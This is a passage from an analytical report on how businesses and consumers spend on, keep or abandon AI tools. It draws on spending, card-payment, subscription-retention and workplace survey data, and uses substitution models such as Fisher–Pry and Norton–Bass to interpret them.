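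These caps are weaker evidence of a ceiling than they appear. Some of the use they removed was waste, because Amazon's employees had been using tokens just to climb the leaderboard. Uber's cap is also about ninety times what the median Ramp customer spends per employee each month, so most workers elsewhere would not come near it. And some firms have not set caps. The data company Databricks puts no limit on its engineers' AI budgets, according to 张.

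A cap in dollars also allows more use as prices fall. $1,500 bought about 1.3 billion tokens at the March price and 2.2 billion at the September price, so an Uber engineer could use 70% more tokens for the same money.

Firms have also hesitated to pay for the best models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, accounted for only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought in the model's first month. It cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, its main rival from OpenAI, and Ramp called it a new upper bound on what businesses will spend on AI. But businesses could buy a good model for half the price, so their choice shows a limit on price, not on use. The most advanced models' share of spending also rose, from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October.

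### Spending that stalls while use keeps growing

Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by just 1.65% in October, according to Kharazian. The average price per million tokens fell by 21% over roughly the same month, so the number of tokens must have risen by about 29% (1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29).

This is a rough estimate, because Ramp's total also includes subscriptions and rented computing. The answer is much the same for spending on tokens alone, which grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. AI companies' sales to these firms therefore look flat even though the firms' token use is growing rapidly.

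Very few firms do most of the spending on AI. Ramp ranks its customers by AI spending per employee, and the table shows the typical firm in each group.

| Ramp customers | Monthly AI spending per employee, October 2026 | Change from September |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $10,200 | Up 9% |
| Top 10% | $801 | Roughly flat |
| Median firm | $16.32 | Up about 6% |

The top 1% of firms provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from these businesses, and most of those firms are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. If that 1% cut its spending by a tenth, all the other firms together would have to spend 40% more to make up for it. Because the top firms are so alike, a fall in technology investment could easily make many of them cut back at once.

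Kharazian worries that AI spending is failing to spread beyond these sectors and calls growth at the median firm sluggish. That is fair in dollars, since the median firm added only 93 cents per employee. But its spending rose 6%, well above the 1.65% growth in the total. At 6% a month, its spending would double in a year but would still take five and a half years to reach today's $801.

An independent survey suggests that the gap isn't limited to Ramp's customers. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports a March 2026 survey of senior American executives. They expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025. But more than half expected to spend no more than $200, while the top 10% of firms planned to spend at least $2,800. Ramp's median is close to that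 $200, at $196 a year, though this may be partly coincidence because the executives also counted hardware, training and IT support.

The executives expected average spending of $3,470 per employee in professional and business services but less than $900 in manufacturing. If AI remains much more useful in offices than on factory floors, many firms may never spend as much per employee as the leaders, however cheap tokens become.

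The online payments company Stripe has a broader measure. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) covers payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses around the world. In the 13 weeks to 8 November, those payments grew at an annual rate of about 80%, down from 140% a few months earlier. The 80% rate is roughly 5% a month, three times the growth Ramp recorded in October.

The two figures can both be right. Ramp measures what American firms spend on its own platform, so its figure reflects the choices of a few heavy users, and it covers only one month. Stripe's index covers payments from customers anywhere, including consumers, and no business can count for more than 5% of it, so one large company's bad month has little effect. The typical AI business on Stripe grew 41% over the past year, while the total grew 103%.

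Ramp and Stripe both have a commercial interest in how people read their data. Ramp sells software for controlling AI spending and a router for choosing between models, so it may gain business when firms worry about their AI bills. Stripe earns fees from the companies in its index, so it has a reason to want them to look healthy. Because these interests are opposed, a slowdown that appears in both datasets is more believable than one that appears in only one. Both show slower growth, but neither company reports that AI spending is falling.

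### Work that AI could take on next

Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and their spending has fallen from its summer peak even though they are using AI more. If AI remained mainly a tool for writing software, the amount of code that firms want would limit how much they spend on it. Better models can raise that limit by making AI useful to other departments.

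Customer support may already be an example. Its share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because firms are using AI models in customer service chatbots. This looks like the start of a new wave of use, but a few firms do most of the spending, so a handful of large chatbot projects could explain much of the increase. Kharazian also expects support teams to rely on cheaper, faster models, so token use could grow much more than spending.

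The time staff have to supervise AI could also limit its use. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens with Kharazian, 2026) finds that businesses' token use follows the working week. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of company card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. If so, token use can't grow much faster than the amount of AI work each employee can oversee, until models become reliable enough to work unattended.

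The weekend figures don't quite prove this, because Sunday's share of weekly use would also fall if office workers' weekday use grew faster than the work agents do alone. A rising Sunday share would be a clearer sign that the limit was easing. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday's share would be about 14%, or one-seventh.

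## When people cancel an AI subscription, do they leave AI or switch?

Customers can stop paying for AI even without a budget cap or a price rise. In the United States, fewer than half of the people who start paying a major AI company are still paying it a year later. Someone who cancels ChatGPT may sign up for Claude, go back to a free ChatGPT account or stop using AI tools. Researchers can see the move to Claude in payment records, but they can't use those records to distinguish people who have given up AI from people with free accounts.

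### How one product can shrink while its category grows

John Fisher and Robert Pry, who worked at General Electric, published the simplest model of replacement in 1971, in *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change*. If f is the new product's share of everything in use, then

f/(1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the date when the two products have equal shares, and k sets the speed. The left side is the ratio of new to old, which grows by the same factor every year. Suppose one in ten exercise machines in the treadmill town is a rowing machine, the rest are treadmills, and the ratio doubles each year. The ratio is 1 to 9 now, 2 to 9 next year and 4 to 9 the year after, so over four years the rowing machines' share goes from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%. This is the logistic curve again, applied to a share instead of a number of users. Fisher and Pry found that it fitted 17 past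 replacements, including detergent for soap and synthetic fibres for natural ones.

A product's share can fall while its number of users rises. If rowing machines go from 10% to 18% of all machines in a year and treadmills go from 90% to 82%, the number of treadmills still grows as long as the total grows by more than 10%. ChatGPT has been in roughly this position. Fortune (2026) reported in February that it was losing consumer market share to Gemini, but ChatGPT's weekly users have since increased by hundreds of millions.

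Fisher and Pry assumed that a new product that wins a few percent of the market will replace the old one completely. This assumption fits detergent better than chatbots, because a subscriber who moves from ChatGPT to Claude in February can move back in August if OpenAI has released a better model.

Norton and Bass (1987) allowed the new product to attract new users as well. Their paper, *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution*, applied the Bass model to generations of memory chips. For two generations, the numbers of users are

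N₁ = m₁F₁(1 − F₂)

N₂ = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

The old product has m₁ potential users, and the new one can attract m₂ more. F₁ and F₂ are Bass curves, each starting when its product goes on sale. The new product gradually attracts the old one's users and fills its own extra market at the same speed.

Take the folding treadmill, which suits 200 more of the town's households than the ordinary kind. If all 400 potential owners of an ordinary treadmill already have one, the model gives:

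| F₂ | Ordinary treadmills in use | Folding treadmills in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 25% | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| 50% | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 90% | 40 | 540 | 580 |

By the halfway point, the maker of ordinary treadmills has lost half its users, but the number of households using a treadmill has risen by a quarter. Someone who saw only that maker's figures could easily conclude that the town was giving up on treadmills.

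But the model assumes that everyone who leaves the old product takes up the new one, so the sum of its two equations, m₁F₁ + m₂F₂, can only grow. Finding out whether people who cancel an AI subscription also switch to another requires tracking them after they cancel.

### What American card payments show

The best data on cancellations come from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses anonymised records of 114 billion credit and debit card payments by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. It tracks payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes Grok. Someone who pays for ChatGPT with a card outside the data would look like a non-subscriber. According to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026), the study reduces this problem by keeping only months in which a person made at least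 20 payments, which leaves 82 million consumers.

In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four services; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. People with incomes above $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people with incomes below $50,000, and under-55s were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people. Nearly all subscribers were on plans costing $30 a month or less.

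Other payment data give similar figures. Bank of America Institute found that about 3% of the bank's households paid for AI services in 2026, typically $20 a month. PNC, another American bank, puts the share at about 2% of households. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 4.5% of consumers pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Consumer Edge found that 5% of people earning at least $150,000 paid for AI, double the share a year earlier.

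About half of American adults use chatbots, and most of them don't pay. Even if every paying user gave up AI for good, the share of Americans using it would fall by only a few percentage points. The effect on how much people use AI would be larger, since people presumably pay because they use the tools a lot.

New subscribers leave quickly. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) gives the share of OpenAI's new customers still paying at four points in their first year. The last column is a calculation of how many of the remaining customers left in an average month.

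| Time since first payment | Still paying OpenAI | Average monthly loss since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | 23% |
| 3 months | 65% | 8% |
| 6 months | 55% | 5% |
| 12 months | About 45% | 3% |

Anthropic and xAI kept about 65% of new customers after one month and 40% after six months. After a year, Anthropic kept about 30% and Google just over 20%. Google's figure may be the hardest to interpret because Google sells its AI plans together with online storage. In the same data, Netflix and Spotify keep around 70% of their subscribers for a year (Faisal, 2026, *Harvard Study*).

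Kitson's explanation for the losses, that users drop their current model whenever a better one appears, accounts for only part of the switching. In the month when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's customers who start paying it rises about 25% above the usual rate, and it is still 23% above that rate the following month. If 20 in every thousand customers normally moved across in a month, 25 would do so after a launch, so four-fifths of that month's switching would have happened anyway. Some people also cancel in protest at a company's conduct, whatever its models can do.

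Customers are also sensitive to price. 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives the estimated price elasticity as about −4.6. Journalists have reported that a 10% price rise would therefore cut demand by 46%, which assumes that the demand curve is a straight line. If the elasticity stayed constant as the price rose, demand would fall by about 35%, which is still a very large drop. The estimate presumably applies to one company raising its price while its rivals do not, so many of the lost customers would switch to a rival. If all the companies raised prices together, subscribers could avoid paying more only by going back to a free version or quitting AI.

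### Loyalty to AI and loyalty to a company

Egan and colleagues also wanted to know why some people pay for two services. These people may like AI so much that they value every service highly, or the services may complement each other, so that having Claude makes ChatGPT more useful. These explanations have different implications for competition, and a single month's payments aren't enough to tell which is right.

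Following the same people over time helps explain why they pay for more than one AI tool. Someone who pays for ChatGPT in the spring and Claude in the autumn probably likes AI tools in general, whereas people who keep paying for both in the same months may be getting something from using them together. The economist Matthew Gentzkow used this idea in 2007 to study whether online newspapers replaced printed ones, and Egan and colleagues built their model on his.

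Researchers have found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI, but have comparatively weak preferences for a particular company. The correlation between a person's taste for OpenAI's products and for Anthropic's is 0.89, according to 凤凰网. The researchers also found that people increasingly treat the services as substitutes, so a second subscription adds less than it used to.

This is good evidence that people who leave one service could be happy with another, but it doesn't show that they sign up for one. In this model, a strong taste for AI mostly distinguishes the 2.9% who pay from those who don't. Someone can care more about having AI than about which company provides it and still decide that the free version is good enough.

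### Seven months or a year

PNC's economists interpret their own data much more optimistically. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports their findings that the average subscription lasts seven months and that subscriptions are "getting stickier".

The two sets of figures conflict less than the headlines do. If customers left at a constant rate, keeping 45% of them for a year would mean losing 6.4% a month, and keeping 20% would mean losing 12.5%. The average subscription would then last one divided by the monthly loss rate, or about 15 months and 8 months respectively. PNC's economists present their average as good news, but it is slightly shorter than the averages implied by the retention rates that Fortune and others reported as bad news.

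Customers are more likely to leave early on, though. The table above shows OpenAI losing 23% of new customers in the first month and about 3% a month by the second half of their first year. On that curve, the average new customer pays for a little over seven of the first twelve months.

PNC's figure may also be low because so many subscribers are recent. The share of households paying for AI rose by about 155% in a year, so for every 100 that were paying a year earlier, 255 were paying at the time of the report. At least 155 of those 255, or 61%, had started within the year. If PNC averaged how long current subscribers had been paying, most could not yet have reached twelve months.

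The share of subscribers a company keeps depends heavily on whether the count includes only new customers or all of them. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses receipts from the email inboxes of a panel of Americans. Of those who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude on 31 December 2025, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. In the card data, only 55% of OpenAI's new customers stay for six months. But about 82% (45 ÷ 55) of those who do are still subscribed at twelve months, almost the same as YipitData's figure for a group that included many long-standing subscribers. The match may be partly luck, because if YipitData missed some cancellations, its figure would be too high.

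A company's overall retention will therefore improve as its growth slows, even if customers don't become more loyal, because a smaller share of its customers will be in their first few months.

Retention can also be high among people who no longer want the product. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023) analyzes card payments for ten popular digital services. When a bank replaces someone's card, they have to update each subscription or let it lapse, which makes them think about whether they still want it. Cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. Many customers had evidently been paying for services they would have cancelled earlier if they had thought about them. The paper estimates that this inertia raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

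An AI subscriber who loses interest in March but doesn't notice the charge until August counts as retained for five extra months. The 3% monthly loss among OpenAI's longer-standing customers may therefore understate how many lose interest, since people who have forgotten their subscription still count as customers. Delayed cancellation also makes switching look like multihoming, because someone who has moved to Claude but not yet cancelled ChatGPT appears to be paying for both by choice.

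### Where the people who cancel go

The retention rates treat everyone who leaves a company as lost, including those who start paying a rival. For paid AI as a whole, the share of a company's new customers still paying someone after a year is

R + (1 − R)s

where R is the share still paying that company and s is the share of the leavers who now pay a rival instead. OpenAI's R is about 45%. If half of its leavers had moved to a rival, paid AI would have kept 72.5% of OpenAI's new customers. If none had, it would have kept 45%.

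The card data put a rough limit on s. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for any of the four services and 2.4% paid for OpenAI's, so 0.5% paid for at least one of the others but not OpenAI's. Everyone in the data who had left OpenAI for one of these rivals must be in that 0.5%.

If all of OpenAI's customers had signed up at an even pace over the previous year, about 61% of them would still be paying in April, based on the retention figures above. For 2.4% of consumers to be paying then, about 3.9% must have signed up and 1.5% must have left OpenAI. The 0.5% could account for at most a third of those who left.

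The true share was probably smaller. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023, so there must be more former customers than this calculation allows for, and some of the 0.5% will never have paid OpenAI. But the card data may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, as Faisal points out, and they leave out accounts that an employer pays for. If a third is right, about 63% of OpenAI's new customers still pay for some AI service after a year, somewhat less than the share Netflix or Spotify keeps by itself.

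So up to the spring of 2026, most people who cancelled ChatGPT seem to have stopped paying for AI, at least with their own cards. They may still have used it. If a large number of people had stopped, surveys of the general population would have shown it, but the share of working-age Americans using generative AI for any purpose rose in every quarter until the small dip in August.

YipitData found the opposite for one group. Of 2,439 panelists who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025, 24.7% were paying only for Claude six months later and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. Since 72.5% were still paying for ChatGPT, about 67.5% must have kept both and about 3% must have dropped both. Nine in ten of those who dropped ChatGPT were still paying for Claude.

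However, these people had already paid for the alternative, and they were only about 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the panel. We can infer little from their choices about what people who subscribe only to ChatGPT do when they cancel. About a fifth of the other 94% had left ChatGPT after six months, and YipitData doesn't show where they went.

Anthropic's number of paying customers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6 in February. So the share of people cancelling ChatGPT who switch to another AI subscription has probably risen since the card data ended.

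### Paying for several services, and what launches do

The more services people use at once, the weaker the evidence from any one cancellation that they have left AI. Fortune cites data from the app analytics firm Apptopia in which one in five AI users used several apps. Customers of the smaller services are more likely to use more than one. In YipitData's panel, 40.7% of people who paid for Perplexity Pro, an AI search service, also paid for ChatGPT or Claude, while only 3.8% of ChatGPT's subscribers had Perplexity Pro, including those who got it as a gift.

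People use additional AI services for particular jobs. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them and Gemini for 25%. Claude had 7% of the market overall but was used for a third of the coding tasks. Companies were also using several providers at once, according to a survey of business leaders in *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025).

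In the card data, multihoming (paying for more than one AI service at once) has declined as the services have become more capable. Egan and colleagues take this as a sign that the services are growing more alike. If the decline continues, more people will hold one subscription at a time, and each company's retention will be a poorer measure of whether people are staying with AI.

When a company launches a new model, it can draw users from rivals, from its own older models, or from people who weren't using AI for that purpose. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin looked for these effects on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many companies' models. New models gained users fast, then levelled off within weeks. Some launches mainly brought in new use, while others mainly drew existing use away from competing models.

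*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* examines consumers instead, using worldwide app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and the study found little sign that the leading assistants were taking users from one another. Another version of the study, *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), notes that app-store data leave out company contracts and API use.

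This is weaker evidence than it seems that the category will keep growing. AI assistants grew in nearly every month between 2023 and 2025, so launches would have coincided with growth even if they had caused none of it. Also, someone who installs Claude and leaves ChatGPT on their phone adds to the category without reducing ChatGPT's installed base, even if they never open ChatGPT again.

The card data and the app-store data can both be right, because a launch can raise switching by a quarter and also bring in people who had never paid. The Norton–Bass model allows for both effects. In that model, the long-run size of the category depends on m₂, the number of people whom only the new product can attract, and nobody has a good estimate of m₂ for AI.

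### When AI stops looking like a chatbot

AI agents are the most likely second generation in the Norton–Bass sense. An agent carries out a job with many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program or booking a trip, whereas a chatbot answers one message at a time. Some people who have no use for a chatbot may want an agent.

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and a Claude subscription includes Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests software. YipitData compared people who cancelled Cursor between July 2025 and January 2026 with people who kept it. From spring 2025 to spring 2026, the share with their own Claude subscription rose by 34.9 percentage points among those who cancelled and by 23.6 points among those who stayed.

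The 11-point gap suggests that some customers who left Cursor replaced it with Claude. The rise among those who stayed with Cursor means that almost a quarter of them added a Claude subscription within a year. YipitData cautions that its figures don't show that Claude replaced Cursor, and some of the people it counts as staying may have left without a cancellation email.

A shift from chatbots to agents would also distort the usual measures of how heavily people use AI. Someone who used to send a chatbot forty messages while planning a holiday might send an agent two, the request and a correction. Messages per user would fall sharply while token use rose sharply, and neither would be a good measure of how much the person relies on AI.

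AI built into other software is even harder to count. In 2025 Google began including Gemini in its Workspace office programs by default and slightly raised the price of the package, and Microsoft made some Copilot features free to business customers. The Information suggested that this could lead companies to cancel ChatGPT or Claude. A firm that did so would disappear from Ramp's index, even if its staff were using AI more than before.

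Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, suggests that integration with personal data may be the key to keeping customers. The example is Personal Intelligence, a feature that Google began rolling out in January 2026 to connect Gemini to a person's Gmail, photos, YouTube and searches. The card data don't support this, since Google had the lowest retention of the four companies, but they end only a few months after the feature arrived. Integration could also lower paid retention if the free features are good enough that people stop needing a paid plan.

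AI built into other products and services can also hide a loss of interest. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, a speaker named Brennan argues that many consumers use AI more because they can't avoid it than because they want to talk to a chatbot, since it answers their Google searches and their calls to company helplines. If Brennan is right, a person could cancel ChatGPT in disgust and still count as a daily AI user. Researchers could detect the change by surveying people about whether they chose to use a tool and for which tasks.

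## How often do workers and employers give up AI after trying it?

At work, the people who use an AI tool usually aren't the people who pay for it. Employees can stop using a tool that their employer still provides, and an employer can withdraw a system already in use. Journalists call both abandonment. They also use the word when a company drops a pilot, a small trial to decide whether to put a system into regular use.

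A count of one of these events is a poor guide to the other two. Suppose an insurer tests five AI systems, drops three and gives its staff the other two. It has abandoned most of its AI projects, but it has also gone from using no AI to using two systems. If the staff then ignore both, the insurer's project records will still show two successes.

### Workers who start and stop

The best evidence on how often workers stop using AI comes from surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup's panel of American employees, with 33,743 workers between 2023 and early 2026. The panel includes 46,067 pairs of consecutive surveys in which the same person reported their AI use. The paper defines frequent users as people who use AI at work at least a few times a week, occasional users as those who use it a few times a month or a year, and non-users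 as those who use it once a year or less.

| In one survey | Non-user in the next | Occasional user in the next | Frequent user in the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-user | 75.4% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| Occasional user | 17.5% | 54.6% | 27.9% |
| Frequent user | 7.1% | 15.5% | 77.3% |

Workers started using AI in 13.5% of the pairs and stopped in 5.5%, so about five started for every two who stopped. The 5.5% understates how often users quit because it is a share of all workers, including those who weren't using AI to begin with. The table implies that about 45% of workers were users in the first survey of each pair, so roughly 12% of users had stopped by the next one.

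That is not an annual rate, because the time between paired surveys varies. Gallup asked about AI once a year until spring 2025 and every quarter after that. Some of the apparent quitting probably also comes from the answer categories. Someone who uses AI twice a year might answer "a few times a year" in one survey and "once a year" in the next, and would then count as having given it up.

If the rates in the table stayed constant, use would level off at about 69% of workers, with around 8% of the workforce starting and another 8% stopping between surveys. The logistic curve fitted to Gallup's recent readings levels off lower, at about 57%. The 69% estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the remaining non-users will keep starting at the same rate even as a growing share of them refuse to use AI.

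Makridis concludes that growth since 2024 has come mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones. This is true of frequent use, but the share of employees using AI at all also rose by ten percentage points between the spring of 2025 and the following winter, so new users are still contributing to growth.

Managers seem to affect how much people use AI. Employees who say their organisation has a clear AI strategy are 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than otherwise similar employees. Makridis finds that people who get useful feedback at work are more likely to report a clear strategy, and suggests that employees judge the strategy by how their managers behave rather than by official announcements. Frequent use could also make the strategy seem clearer, since someone who uses AI every day is more likely to know what their employer plans to do with it. Makridis works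 at Gallup, which sells management advice and so has an interest in the result.

Frequent AI use may also wear people out when nobody has explained what the AI is for. Among workers who changed jobs, frequent use without a clear strategy was associated with burnout about 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of that difference disappeared when there was a clear strategy. Burnout could lead people to stop using AI, though overwork may also lead employees to turn to it.

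### Microsoft's coding agents

Surveys depend on people remembering what they did. Microsoft has a more direct record of what its own engineers did. In early 2026, it offered them two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot CLI, which is made by GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary. An engineer types a request into a text window, and the agent reads, writes and runs code to carry it out.

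*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) combined usage logs with personnel records for tens of thousands of engineers from 5 January to 29 April. Its analysis of who tries an agent and who keeps it covers only Copilot CLI and excludes engineers who had access to Claude Code, so that everyone in the sample faced the same choice. Engineers counted as having tried the tool if they opened it once, and as having kept it if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days, or about half of their working days.

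The table shows how much various circumstances changed the odds of trying the tool and of keeping it. The first three rows compare engineers with those who had no such colleagues using the tool, and the last two compare them with those who had done none of the activity. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues usually review before accepting.

| Circumstance | Odds of trying it | Odds of keeping it |
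|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same manager's manager used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| At least a quarter of the engineer's regular code reviewers used it | +54% | Similar rise |
| Used an older version of Copilot, built into the code editor, on 60 or more days in the previous quarter | +83% | Down 12% to 15% |
| Created two or more pull requests a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |

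The 216% is an increase in the odds of trying the tool in any given week, so the effect accumulates over time. If an engineer with no such colleagues had a 2% chance of trying the tool each week, an engineer surrounded by users would have a chance of about 6%. Over 16 weeks, 28% of the first group would try it, compared with 63% of the second.

Colleagues therefore made much more difference to whether engineers tried the tool than to whether they kept it. Seniority and years at the company made little difference to either. However, Murphy-Hill et al. can't tell whether engineers copied their colleagues or whether similar engineers tend to work together.

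Engineers who already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try Copilot CLI but less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to return to. If so, some who gave up Copilot CLI were switching back to another AI tool.

The paper gives only relative odds, so it is evidence about who gives up but not about what share of engineers do. The 14-day test is also crude, since it counts an engineer who saves the agent for one big job a week as having dropped it. It also counts someone who uses the agent daily for two weeks and never again as having kept it.

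A second part of the study compared engineers who used either agent in the first week of the rollout with engineers who never used one. The users completed about 24% more pull requests than Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate they would have without the agents. If the gain came from novelty, it should have faded. It fell from 29% in February to 20% in March and April, but that drop is small enough to be chance. An earlier study of the AI code editor Cursor found that the gains from using it had disappeared by the third month. Four months is a short time for judging whether gains last, and engineers who start in the first week are likely to be the most enthusiastic.

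Shortly after the study ended, Microsoft announced that it would end Claude Code licences for most engineers and told them to move to Copilot CLI. In Anthropic's figures, this would look like many programmers abandoning an AI agent, but Microsoft had told them to switch to another one. Murphy-Hill and colleagues stopped collecting data before the change for this reason. They are Microsoft employees, and they acknowledge that working for a company that sells AI tools may have influenced their choices.

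### Smaller studies of why people stay

Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, studied software developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms. They followed 17 developers at one company for six months, then surveyed 154 developers at various firms about whether they intended to keep using generative AI. Developers who thought the tools made them more productive were the most likely to say they would, followed by those who enjoyed using them and those who found them easy to use. Pressure or encouragement from colleagues made no significant difference.

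At Microsoft, by contrast, people whose colleagues used the tool were more likely to keep using it. But a sample of 154 could easily miss a moderate effect, and Calefato and colleagues measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. Both studies found that whether people keep using a tool depends a lot on whether it helps with work they already do.

Some users keep using AI tools despite errors. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates who donated their ChatGPT histories. Students tended to use ChatGPT less after a week with more wrong or inconsistent answers, but students who got more such answers also kept using it for longer overall. One student continued through a 141-turn session full of mistakes, testing small variations of a line of code to see what ChatGPT would accept.

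The strongest predictor of heavier use the next week was ChatGPT admitting a mistake and apologising, ahead of success at any kind of task. Apologies without a working fix didn't have the same result. Ammari and colleagues conclude that students stop using ChatGPT when a failed exchange isn't repaired, rather than when it makes an error.

This evidence is thin, partly because the students chose to donate their histories. The link between errors and staying could also arise because someone who uses ChatGPT for a year has more time to run into errors than someone who uses it for a month. And the histories end when the students donated them, so a student who seems to have quit may still be using ChatGPT. The next section covers experiments, which can separate these explanations better.

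### The survey behind the "rebellion"

In April 2026, Fortune reported that white-collar workers were rebelling against AI. Its source was a survey that WalkMe paid an independent agency to carry out. WalkMe, which is owned by the software company SAP, sells software that helps employees use other software, so it benefits when employers worry that their staff aren't using the tools they have bought.

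WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026) found that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand at least once in the past 30 days, and another 33% hadn't used AI at all. In *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) combined the two figures under the headline claim that 80% of workers "outright refuse" to adopt AI. But Lichtenberg also explains that the 33% aren't resisting AI and that their employers haven't reached them.

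Doing one task by hand in a month is also a very low bar for refusal. Someone who uses AI every day but writes a single condolence email without it counts among the 54% who bypassed AI. WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), the full report, reports that over half of workers use AI at least once a week. Since only 67% of workers have used AI at all, at least 37% must both use it weekly and have bypassed it in the past month, which is at least two-thirds of those who bypassed it.

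The survey covered 3,750 people in 14 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, but only 2,050 of them were ordinary employees. The other 1,700 were senior leaders. The wording of the main result also varies. The full report describes workers who abandon their "enterprise tools", which could include software without AI, such as an expenses system.

In WalkMe's survey, 37% of workers skip AI because using it means moving data by hand between systems, and 28% stop partway through a task when the AI loses track of what they are doing. Better connections between AI and office software could fix both problems. The survey also found that 45% of workers had used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, so logs of approved tools alone would undercount AI use.

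### Pilots that companies drop

The most widely quoted figure on failed AI projects comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025). It reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before putting them into production rose from 17% to 42% in a year.

S&P Global surveyed 1,006 people in October and November 2024. Johnston (2025), in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*, describes them as mid-level and senior professionals, in IT and other departments, in North America and Europe. S&P Global asked them what percentage of AI proofs of concept their organisation abandoned before production. A proof of concept is a small version built to see whether an idea works. The average answer was 46%, and 42% of respondents said more than half.

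So the 42% comes from employees' estimates about projects involving any kind of AI, and it doesn't count companies that stopped using AI. The figure is also older than many reports suggest. Lazzaro (2025), in *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*, reports a rise from 17% in 2024 to 42% "so far this year", but S&P Global conducted the two surveys in late 2023 and late 2024.

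In the same period, the share of these organisations with generative AI in production rose from 41% to 60%. Companies can use more AI while dropping more projects. Suppose a company runs two pilots one year and keeps one, then runs ten the next year and keeps four. It dropped 50% of its pilots in the first year and 60% in the second, so it now counts among the companies that abandon most of their projects, even though it has five AI systems in use instead of one.

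S&P Global blames the higher failure rate on companies rushing, which is plausible but has little support in its own survey. Companies that considered speed of delivery when choosing projects had neither more nor fewer failures than others. Companies with fewer failures were more likely to have checked whether they had the data a project needed (54%, compared with 42% of companies with more failures).

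The next edition of the survey suggests that AI projects also get stuck. Many remain in limited deployment, though companies think most of their projects deliver value (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026, *Agentic AI Use Cases*). S&P Global doesn't count a project that never spreads beyond one department as a failure, but such a project adds little to the use of AI.

Whether 46% is a lot depends on how often other projects fail. The Standish Group, a consultancy that surveys software projects, reported that companies cancelled 31% of them in 1994, and it classed 19% as failures in 2020. Researchers have criticised its definitions, and an academic survey by Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru found lower cancellation rates, of about 16% in 2005 and 12% in 2007. But these figures cover projects that companies had already decided to build. A proof of concept helps a company make that decision, so companies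 should expect to drop many of them. The research firm Gartner predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025, according to APMdigest's *Gartner*.

The other famous figure, that "95% of AI pilots fail", has even less to do with abandonment. It comes from a 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Makridis explains that the 95% are organisations that reported no measurable return from generative AI. A company whose staff all used AI every day could be among them if it hadn't measured the effect on its profits.

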